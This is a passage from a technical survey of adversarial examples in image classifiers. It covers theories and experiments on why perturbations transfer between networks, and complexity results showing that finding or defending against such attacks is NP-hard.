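Here d is distance, and A and B are the parts of M that the classifier has learned to label + and −. The factor s is positive when x is closer to A than to B. The multiplier m equals 1 on the manifold, falls to 0 at a distance ρ from it, and is negative further away. Since ρ is less than ε, an attacker can reverse the prediction by pushing an input off the manifold.

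The source and target may have learned different sets A and B, but they share the same multiplier m. If a perturbation within the budget changes the source's prediction on a natural input in one of the parts that the source has learned, it must change the sign of m, because the source's A and B are at least 2ε apart and the perturbation can't change the sign of the source's s. The target has the same m, and its own s also keeps its sign, so the target's prediction changes too.

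The argument does not depend on the source's accuracy. A source that swaps the two labels misclassifies every natural input, but all its adversarial examples still transfer to a perfectly accurate target. The model therefore predicts that an inaccurate source can be as useful as an accurate one if both behave the same way off the manifold.

That shared behaviour is an assumption. If each classifier's multiplier instead depends on the parts of M that the classifier has learned, Chen and Liu prove that, for many inputs, the source's adversarial examples do not transfer. If M curves sharply, moving away from one part of it can bring the input close to another part, and some inputs then have no adversarial example within the budget. Chen and Liu offer this as a reason why transfer attacks often fail.

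One problem with the model is that it implies random noise would work almost as well as an attack. Suppose M has 100 dimensions, the input space has 3,072, and M is nearly flat around the input. The component of a random perturbation perpendicular to M then has about 98% of the perturbation's length. Noise of size ε would therefore reverse nearly every prediction unless ρ were almost as large as ε. Szegedy and colleagues found that real networks withstand such noise.

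Chen and Liu's evidence supports only a weaker assumption than their proof needs. They trained a small network on points in a plane within three-dimensional space and found that its score fell as the input moved away from the plane, but the proof needs the score to change sign. They also replaced the two classifiers with ReLU networks, the type used in practice. For these networks, which approximate the original classifiers to within 0.1, they could prove only that the perturbation reduces the target's confidence, not that it changes the prediction.

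### What the classifiers must have in common

| | Similarity required | Role of architecture | Perturbation the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Predictions that agree on most inputs, which low ordinary risk ensures | None | No, only proof that one exists |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Weights aligned with the difference of the class means | Enters through the features | Yes, from the class means |
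| Charles and colleagues, linear classifiers | No errors on the same training set | Linear only | Yes, but its size has no limit |
| Charles and colleagues, networks | No errors on the same training set | One hidden layer, non-negative output weights | Yes, but it may be as large as the difference between two real inputs |
| Chen and Liu | The same multiplier; the source may have high ordinary risk | Both classifiers must be products s·m | Yes, any successful attack on the source |

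None of these geometric proofs assumes that the classifiers have similar adversarial risk, whereas the minimax guarantee needs a target whose adversarial risk is close to V. But the minimax guarantee covers every architecture with an attack fixed in advance, and none of the geometric proofs does both. Fawzi and colleagues cover every architecture but choose the perturbation after seeing both classifiers. The other proofs give the attacker a perturbation only for restricted kinds of classifiers.

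## What experiments show about transfer between networks

Each geometric proof assumes that the source and target are similar in some way. Experiments can measure how similar trained networks are and whether transfer increases with similarity. The main explanations date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly concern classifiers trained without adversarial training (ordinary classifiers). Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined larger networks, robustly trained networks and image classifiers with hand-designed features.

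### Gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss L as linear near each input, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they counted shared attack directions. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε who knows only the source moves each input by ε along the gradient of the source's loss, ∇L_s. The target's loss then rises by

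ε · ‖∇L‖ · R, with R = (∇L_s · ∇L) / (‖∇L_s‖ ‖∇L‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows the target can move along ∇L, which makes R equal to 1. R is therefore the share of the possible increase in loss that a transferred perturbation achieves. With R = 0.2, a transferred perturbation must be five times as large as a direct one to raise the loss as much.

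In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the gradients of the 60° classifier and the optimal classifier have a cosine of 1/2. An attack on the 60° classifier therefore shifts the optimal classifier's score by only half the budget, which is why it caused an error of 0.067 instead of 0.159. An attack with a small R can still be much more effective than random noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given gradient, so an R of 0.1 is about five times as large.

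Demontis and colleagues connect transfer with three quantities. Two of them, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment R, appear in the formula. The third is the variability of the source's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes when the attacker retrains the source on a new sample from the same distribution. If the variability is high, PGD may climb to a peak that exists only in that source's loss. The linear formula does not capture this because a linear loss has no local peaks.

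One set of experiments used the MNIST digits 8 and 9, with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 5. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each source on a separate 5,900, and results were averaged over ten random splits. The classifiers were support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Each method had a complex version and a simpler one with similar accuracy, usually obtained by penalising large weights more heavily. Wherever gradients could be computed, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was less vulnerable to direct attack. Attacks also tended to transfer better when the source was a simpler version or when its gradients aligned well with the target's. Experiments on Android malware and photographs of faces supported the same conclusions.

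The size of the target's gradient does not depend on the source. A target with large gradients fails more often under every attack, so a high transfer rate alone doesn't show that two networks are alike. The rate has to be compared with the target's error under a direct attack. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient size and loss variability are comparable only between classifiers trained by the same method, whereas alignment can be compared across methods.

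### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) replaces the linear approximation with a limit on curvature. A network is β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β times the distance between any two inputs. The theorems concern targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An attack transfers if the source and the target both label the original correctly and both give the attacker's label to the perturbed copy. The probability of this is at most

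(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1+S)/2)) − βε²],

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two networks' average losses on unperturbed data, and B is the largest size of either gradient. S is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input and label, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network has for the attacker's label before the attack. (Inputs that really belong to that label must be left out, or ℓ_min would be close to 0.)

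The bound holds because a single perturbation can't align fully with two very different gradients, so it must have less effect on at least one of the networks. To illustrate the effect of curvature with invented numbers, let ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ_min = 4, ε = 1 and B = 1.85.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical gradients (S = 1) | At most 100%, so no restriction | The bound does not apply |
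| Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) | At most 16% | At most 41% |

Perpendicular gradients limit transfer much less when the networks' losses curve strongly as the input changes, because the gradient at the original input is then a poor predictor of the loss at a distance ε from that input.

*TRS* also gives a lower bound on the transfer rate, which rises with S′, the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input and label. The bound is weak unless S′ is high. Suppose the attack always fools the source, neither network makes ordinary errors, and the term that depends on the target is close to 0, as the paper argues. The guaranteed transfer rate is then at most 1 − √(2 − 2S′), which is 55% for S′ = 0.9 and 0% for S′ = 0.5. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to have a cosine above 0.5 at every possible input, so the theorem supports a link between alignment and transfer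 but can't predict observed transfer rates.

The paper's experiments trained several networks together and combined their predictions. One version penalised only the cosine between the networks' gradients. Another also penalised the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image, which makes the networks smoother. With the cosine penalty alone, PGD reduced the accuracy of the combined predictions to 0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and on MNIST at 0.1. With both penalties, accuracy under attack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.0% on MNIST. But smoother networks are also harder to attack directly, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from reduced transfer.

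### Fragile features or quirks of one network

Gradient alignment describes when perturbations transfer, but it doesn't explain why the gradients of separately trained networks align. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the alignment to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that isn't robust helps a classifier on ordinary data, but an attacker can change inputs so that the feature misleads the classifier.

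Their main experiment tested whether such fragile features are enough to classify real images.

1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose a new label at random, for example "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Put the perturbed dog into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set only, and test it on the original, unmodified test images.

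The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it was accurate on the original test images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs. In another experiment, the researchers altered the training images so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network.

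Ilyas and colleagues infer that perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same task are likely to learn similar fragile features. This explanation is compatible with V = 0, because a fragile feature can be present in the data even if some other classifier ignores it and makes no errors under attack. In Frank and Niles-Weed's theory, the data alone determine the minimax attack, whereas in this explanation transfer also depends on what the networks learn. The altered MNIST images of Tramèr and colleagues show that two accurate classifiers need not learn the same features.

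One objection to the definition is that the sum of two features can count as useful and fragile even when the useful one is robust and the fragile one carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that a network trained on such sums would not have done well on the original test images.

Preetum Nakkiran's counterexample, also from 2019, is more direct. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and do not exploit fragile features, so training on them does not produce a network that works on ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to a single network. Ilyas and colleagues cite this construction and agree that vulnerability can have other causes. It is consistent with their explanation of transfer, under which perturbations without predictive features should not transfer.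 Researchers still dispute how often an ordinary attack finds each kind.

Newer results suggest that plain PGD mostly finds weaknesses specific to the network it attacks. Wang and colleagues studied shared vulnerabilities by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and testing the perturbations on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional design, while ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. The 500 test images came from a set compatible with ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and every tested network labelled the original images correctly.

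| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average transfer rate at 4/255 | Average transfer rate at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong label | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| OPS, any wrong label | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| PGD, one chosen label | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS, one chosen label | 0.3% | 11.7% |

OPS, an attack designed for transfer, was the most successful of the seven tested here. PGD fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99% to 100% of the images in every case, but the other three networks never predicted the chosen label. They should sometimes have predicted it if PGD's perturbations added predictive features of that label that all four networks use. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that two classifiers often made the same mistake, but they tested this on MNIST and counted only examples that fooled both.

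These zeros may depend on the source. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) examined how robust and fragile features are related within a network, and used that relationship to construct targeted attacks that transferred very effectively. It argues that perturbations that look meaningless to people can still be tied to features with a recognisable meaning.

### Classifiers with hand-designed features

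If transfer requires similar learned features, a classifier that uses fixed features should be harder to fool. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG converts an image to greyscale, divides it into small cells and records how strongly edges of each direction appear in each cell. They computed perturbations on VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. They then tested the perturbations on four standard classifiers and a small neural network, all trained on HOG features.

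At a budget of 4/255, the fast gradient sign method lowered the four standard classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that classified the images directly, lost 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

However, they attacked the same images they had trained the classifiers on. The table compares accuracy on these training images with cross-validated accuracy, which they measured on held-out images. All figures are for one HOG setting.

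| Classifier on HOG features | Held-out images, no attack | Training images, no attack | Training images, attack at 4/255 | Training images, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| RBF support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

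The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on training images perturbed at 4/255 than on unperturbed new images. An unperturbed training image is one of its own three nearest neighbours, and even a harmless change can remove that advantage. The decision tree and the RBF machine also fell roughly to their accuracy on unperturbed new images. For these three classifiers, most of the drop at 4/255 could come from losing the benefit of memorisation, not from a successful attack. The linear machine had memorised almost nothing, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is better evidence of transfer. At 8/255, all four classifiers fell well below their accuracy on unperturbed new images.

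Hsain and colleagues do not report a test with random noise of the same size, so the drops may partly reflect HOG's sensitivity to any disturbance. As a check on the size of the perturbations, they report an average cosine of 0.83 between original and perturbed images at 8/255. But for an image of normal brightness, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel leaves the cosine above 0.99. Either they computed the cosine on something other than the pixel values, or the perturbations were larger than stated.

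The single-step attack was more effective than PGD in all 32 combinations of HOG setting and standard classifier. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts too closely to the source, and describe the result as a reversal of the usual order. The single-step attack was also more effective on AlexNet, so the reversal isn't specific to hand-designed features. The single-step attack shifts almost every pixel by the full budget, which PGD need not do, and this larger overall change might explain the difference.

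The study did not measure or match the targets' adversarial risk. All the classifiers learned from the same images, and CIFAR-10 images contain edges that both VGG16 and HOG can use. This overlap would be enough to explain the results. The minimax theorem adds little to the explanation, because V is probably close to 0 for CIFAR-10 at these budgets.

### Robustly trained networks at a small budget

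Robustly trained networks are a better test of the minimax theory, because its guarantee gets stronger as the target's adversarial risk approaches V. Wang and colleagues compared the four ordinary networks described above with four adversarially trained networks of the same architectures, taken from RobustBench. The following figures are error rates under PGD at 4/255, again on 500 images. The diagonal shows direct attacks.

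| Source (all robust) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Average transfer rate as a share of the direct error | 22% | 12% | 23% | 14% |

The transfer rate averaged only 5.8%, but these networks were also hard to attack directly. Transfer averaged 18% of the direct error. For the ordinary networks, the corresponding figure was about 3%, assuming direct PGD fools nearly all of them, as it does the ResNet-50.

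Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between two networks by computing the gradient of each network's loss and marking every colour value of the image as +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the gradient there was positive, negative or negligible. They took the cosine between the two resulting maps. The cosine was close to zero for two ordinary networks and for an ordinary and a robust one, but consistently positive for two robust ones. Transfer followed the same pattern, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' formula. Robust networks have smaller gradients, so every attack does less damage, but their gradients are better aligned with each other, so a larger share of that damage transfers.

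Wang and colleagues also found that OPS was hardly better than PGD among the robust networks, with an average transfer rate of 5.9%. They conclude that transfer between these networks comes from shared sensitivity and not from a sophisticated attack. Another reason may be that OPS was a weak attack on these networks. Applied directly, it fooled them on 4.4% to 17.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% for PGD. At a perturbation size of 16/255, OPS was ahead again, with an average transfer rate of 48.5% against 37.2%.

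The study found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. Each system combined the same language model with a different visual encoder, the network that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Perturbations made on the ordinary encoder, CLIP, caused errors in at most 0.6% of cases when the target used a robust encoder. Perturbations transferred between robust encoders caused errors in 6.0% to 11.8% of cases, but even direct attacks reached only about 13%.

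The highest transfer rates in the study, averaging 80.4% at 4/255, are for purifiers, which try to remove perturbations from an image before a classifier sees it. But every purifier passed its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50, so these are not transfer rates between separately trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer. Perturbations made using a simple averaging filter as the source fooled DiffPure, a stronger purifier, 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a source closer to DiffPure in design. The choice of purifier therefore affects transfer, but the shared classifier may still account for much of the 80.4%.

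### Robustly trained networks at a large budget

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 2/255. They tested transfer on a subset of these, using four small networks (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack, called momentum integrated gradients, averages the source's gradients over a series of images that runs from black to the full picture, and adds momentum. They tested it on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

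Awad and colleagues report the targets' accuracy after the attack. The robust targets were less accurate to begin with, so the last column gives the share of the original accuracy that was lost, calculated from the study's full results.

| Source and target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust to ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
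| Ordinary to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Perturbations from robust sources did more damage than those from ordinary sources to both kinds of target, but the difference was far larger for robust targets. Possible damage to the image itself, the earlier concern about budgets of 16/255, can't explain all of this, because robust targets lost only a quarter of their accuracy to perturbations of the same maximum size from ordinary sources.

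To explain the transfer, Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes networks rely on parts of objects that many networks recognise. They support this with a few pictures showing which pixels influence a prediction. For an image of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. These pictures illustrate the idea but don't measure how much of the transfer it explains.

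The budget also limits what we can learn from this experiment about nearly optimal classifiers. The eight adversarially trained targets are robust at their training budget, but transfer was measured at 16/255, which is eight times larger. A direct PGD attack at just 5/255 reduced their accuracy to between 6.3% and 12.8%. A larger budget can only make the worst attack stronger, so each target has an adversarial risk above 87% at 16/255. People can still recognise most photographs after such a change, so V is probably far lower, and these networks are probably far from optimal at that budget.

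### The effect of architecture

Awad and colleagues' results for individual pairs also show how much architecture affects transfer. For each type of pair, the table gives the average share of the target's original accuracy that the attack removed.

| Source and target architecture | Both ordinary | Both robust |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 65% | 86% |
| Transformer to transformer (one pair each) | 60% | 90% |
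| Convolutional to transformer | 37% | 72% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 47% | 63% |

Transfer was stronger between networks of the same type, whether ordinary or robust. (For the robust transformer pair, this report uses the accuracy after the attack from the paper's full table, 6.9%; the paper's text gives 11.95%.) Two closely related ordinary networks can be as vulnerable to each other's perturbations as two robust ones. Perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary DenseNet201, a deeper version of the same design, from 74.8% to 8.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may not find a network so closely related to it, so Awad and colleagues consider robust networks the more practical sources.

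Perturbations can transfer poorly between networks that share an architecture but were trained differently. Wang and colleagues made PGD perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. The transfer rate was 0.4%, although a direct attack fooled the robust network on 32.2% of the images. The transfer rate from the robust network to the ordinary one was 5.6%, compared with 100% for a direct attack. Perturbations from robust networks with different architectures transferred to the robust ResNet-50 at much higher rates than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, at 6.8% to 7.4%.

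### Shared training or the minimax theory

Shared data can't fully explain why robust networks have similar weaknesses. Ordinary and robust networks trained for the same ImageNet task also shared data, yet perturbations from ordinary networks rarely worked on robust ones. In Awad and colleagues' study, every robust network was also trained against the same attack, with the same procedure and budget. Each had to stop relying on features that this attack could reverse, and that alone may have made their remaining features similar.

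Results from the visual encoders give some support to this explanation. Two of the three robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, were adversarially trained without labels. Perturbations transferred between these two at rates of 11.6% and 11.8%, but at only 6.0% to 7.0% between either of them and the third, TeCoA. The direct error was nearly the same for all three, so differences in vulnerability are unlikely to explain the gap. With only three encoders, though, other differences between them could be responsible.

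The minimax theorem guarantees almost none of the transfer between Wang and colleagues' robust classifiers. Two photographs with different labels almost always differ by more than twice the budget in at least one colour value, as with the CIFAR-10 images, so V for the 500 images is almost certainly 0.

PGD on the robust ConvNeXt-B caused an error of at least 5.0% in all four robust networks. Meunier and colleagues' version of the theorem, which applies to a restricted family of classifiers, therefore implies that no random mixture of the four can have an adversarial risk below 5.0% on these images. This guarantee does not cover a fifth network or explain why the four share a weakness.

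If, however, the four networks come close to the best that networks of this general kind can achieve, a minimax attack for the whole family would cause at least a fixed amount of error in each of them. This amount would be the largest share of the direct error for the most robust target, because its direct error is the smallest. In the PGD results, ConvNeXt-B was the most robust target, but transferred perturbations achieved only 12% of its direct error, the lowest share of the four. ConvNeXt-B was not an especially good source either, as its perturbations were the least effective of the three transferred sets against ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

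This is weak evidence against the minimax explanation, because PGD on a single source may not find a minimax attack, and a transfer rate of 1.7% on 500 images represents only about nine images. Wang and colleagues also did not match the networks' adversarial risks, which ranged from at least 14% to at least 42%. A more decisive experiment would compare networks with equal adversarial risk, some trained on the same data against the same attack and others on separate data against different attacks. Perturbations should transfer about equally well in both groups if closeness to the optimum causes transfer, but much less well in the second group if shared training causes it.

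## Why the best attack on one network is hard to compute

A best-response attack on a single network can be computed separately for each input. The attacker has to find a change within the budget that makes the network err on that input, if one exists. PGD usually finds one quickly on an ordinary network. But no known algorithm does so in a reasonable time for every network and input, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no such algorithm exists.

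### NP-hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes far longer. One such question is whether any perturbation within a given size limit fools a network. The evidence is the perturbation itself, which we can check by measuring its size and running the network on the perturbed input.

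A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

The standard example is 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking one choice is easy, but 50 variables allow about 10¹⁵ choices.

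### A network that computes a formula

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network, which is built from weighted sums and the function max(0, t). Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the terms are x₁, 1 − x₂ and x₃.

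| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Terms | y | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 − max(0, −1) = 1 | True |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 − max(0, 0) = 1 | True |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 | False |

The ReLU keeps y at 1 when two or three terms are true. The network then adds up the outputs for all m clauses. Because the ReLU stops a clause with three true terms from making up for false clauses, the total is m only if every clause is true. A method that can tell whether some input brings the total to m can therefore solve 3-SAT.

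This argument assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1. If intermediate values were allowed, setting every variable to 1/2 would give each clause a sum of 3/2 and hence y = 1, even when no true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues try to exclude intermediate values with an extra test. For a small constant c, they compute t = max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for each input and require t to lie between 0 and c. The test as printed doesn't work, because x = 1/2 gives t = 0, which is allowed. Requiring t to equal c repairs the proof, since inputs between 0 and 1 meet that condition only at x = 0 and x = 1.

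The theorem in *Reluplex* concerns any linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the special case of an ordinary ℓ∞ attack is already NP-complete. In their construction, every coordinate of the original input is 1/2 and the budget is 1/2, so the attacker can reach any point with coordinates between 0 and 1. A coordinate above 1/2 counts as true and any other as false. The network decides which with two ReLUs:

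step(t) = [max(0, t) − max(0, t − μ)] / μ, where t = x − 1/2.

The value μ is the smallest possible difference between two stored values, which exists because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. The step is 0 for t ≤ 0 and 1 for t ≥ μ, and no stored value falls in between. The network outputs label 1 if the formula is true and the input differs from the original, and label 0 otherwise. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true. With the single clause above, moving the input to (1, 0, 0) changes the label, but moving it to (0, 1, 0) does not.

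The result also covers other norms and attacks that aim for one chosen label. With two classes, maximising a loss that falls as the margin grows is no easier, because the highest loss within the budget determines whether any error is possible. The perturbed input is enough to prove that an attack succeeded, but no known method of proving that no adversarial example exists always gives a proof that is short and quick to check.

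### Approximate solutions

An attacker may be content with a perturbation somewhat larger than the smallest one that works. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even this can be hard when the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, measures the perturbation. Let r₀ be the smallest ℓ1 size that changes the prediction. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if its answer is always between r₀ and αr₀. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of

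(1 − o(1)) ln n

for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as n grows. For scale, ln n is about 9.2 when n is 10,000, although the theorem describes growth and doesn't fix a value for any particular size.

The proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a larger collection. The network has one input per set, originally 0, and changing it to 1 means choosing that set. It has one hidden neuron per element, with the same formula as a clause in 3-SAT, so the neuron outputs 1 if at least one chosen set contains the element. The final output is positive only when all of these neurons output 1. Suppose the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. Changing the first two inputs covers every element and changes the prediction, with a perturbation of ℓ1 size 2. Changing the first and third inputs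 is a perturbation of the same size, but it leaves out element 4, so the prediction doesn't change. The smallest perturbation has the same size as the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within this factor. Weng and colleagues prove this version first and then add neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

This proof depends on the choice of norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation that chooses every set is no larger than one that chooses a single set, so the construction does not show that the ℓ∞ attacks used in most transfer experiments are hard to compute.

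### Building robustness into the parameters

A defender who trains a network asks whether there are parameters for which no perturbation changes the label. Checking any given parameters means answering the attacker's question of whether some perturbation changes the label. Marro and Lombardi proved that the defender's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. If the hierarchy's levels are distinct, as complexity theorists generally expect, then even a device that solved every attack problem instantly would not make robust training solvable in polynomial time. Their proof divides the variables of a formula into two groups. The defender sets the first group through the network's parameters, and the attacker sets the second through the input. The defender succeeds if no choice by the attacker makes the formula true.

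Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason why attackers have broken so many defences. The theorem supports that explanation only in part. It asks for robustness at a single input, which a network that always predicts the same label achieves trivially. The problem becomes hard because the theorem lets the designer of the problem restrict which parameters are valid, and the proof allows only certain parameters with values of 0 or 1. Real defenders can choose their weights freely but need good accuracy on many inputs. (The order can also reverse for a defence that checks each input as it arrives.)

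Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, address the trivial solution for quadratic classifiers, whose score is a quadratic function of the input. They construct a set of labelled points that a quadratic classifier can label correctly only if it is close to a given one. Deciding whether some quadratic classifier is robust on all the points is then hard, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP. This is better evidence that training a classifier to be both accurate and robust can be hard, but it concerns only quadratic classifiers and specially chosen data.

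### An attack that runs in polynomial time

For a linear classifier, a single step of full size ε is the best ℓ∞ attack. For a quadratic classifier, the attacker has to maximise a function of the perturbation z that contains products zᵢzⱼ, with every coordinate between −ε and ε. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time method with an approximation guarantee.

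1. Replace each number zᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most ε, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that algorithms can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.
2. Let g be positive when the attack succeeds. Every permitted perturbation corresponds to a permitted set of vectors, so the maximum of the new problem is at least the true maximum. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget.
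3. Otherwise, turn the vectors back into numbers by projecting them onto a random direction. On average, the resulting perturbation gives g the value of the relaxed maximum. Some coordinates may exceed ε, but with high probability none exceeds it by more than a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates.

The method therefore either finds an adversarial example within Cε√(log n), for some constant C, or proves that none exists within ε. (Marro and Lombardi describe this result without the extra factor, but the two outcomes refer to different budgets.)

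In a small example, ε = 1 and g(z) = −z₁z₂ − z₂z₃ − z₁z₃ − 1.2. At least two of the three numbers must share a sign, so the first three terms add up to at most 1. This means g is at most −0.2, and no attack succeeds. The relaxation, however, allows three unit vectors 120° apart, which makes each inner product −1/2 and gives a maximum of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Because this maximum is positive, the relaxation fails to prove that the classifier is robust. The failure is mild, because an attack does succeed once the budget exceeds √1.2 ≈ 1.1.

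Awasthi and colleagues then extend the method to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They use the identity max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and write |t| as the largest value of yt for y between −1 and 1. Neurons that can help the attacker contribute products of y and z, as in the quadratic problem, and the other neurons contribute penalties. A negative relaxed maximum still proves robustness. But the guarantee that the method finds an attack within a slightly larger budget now depends on properties of the relaxation's solution, which nobody can determine from the network beforehand. The researchers call this unsatisfactory and leave finding a better guarantee as an open problem.

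The new attack was tested on an adversarially trained network with 1,024 hidden neurons, using MNIST digits and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It fooled the network on 297 of 300 images on which PGD had succeeded. It also succeeded on 244 of 800 images on which PGD had failed, so the network was vulnerable on at least 30% of the sampled images that appeared safe under PGD. The attack is slow because it must solve a separate semidefinite program for each image and each wrong label the attacker wants to try, and each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer.

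### Why PGD stops short

PGD can end at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than nearby but not as high as elsewhere within the budget. Suppose an input has a single coordinate that starts at 0, the budget is 1, the true label is +, and the score is

f(x) = 1 − x/2 − 3.5·max(0, −x − 1/2).

The score is 1 at x = 0. To the right, it falls to 0.5 at x = 1, where the classification is still correct. To the left, it rises to 1.25 at x = −1/2 and then falls to −0.25 at x = −1, where the classification is wrong. PGD from x = 0 moves right and never finds this error. From a random starting point, it moves left only if that point is below −1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. Ten random starts would find the error with probability about 94%.

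Restarts help much less when the input has many coordinates. If it has 30 and the score is the sum of f over all of them, PGD needs to move at least 20 coordinates to the left, and the chance that a random start leads it to do this is less than two in a million. Yet an attacker who examined each coordinate separately would immediately find the worst perturbation, which sets them all to −1. PGD can therefore fail on problems that are easy to solve, so its failures are not evidence of NP-hardness.

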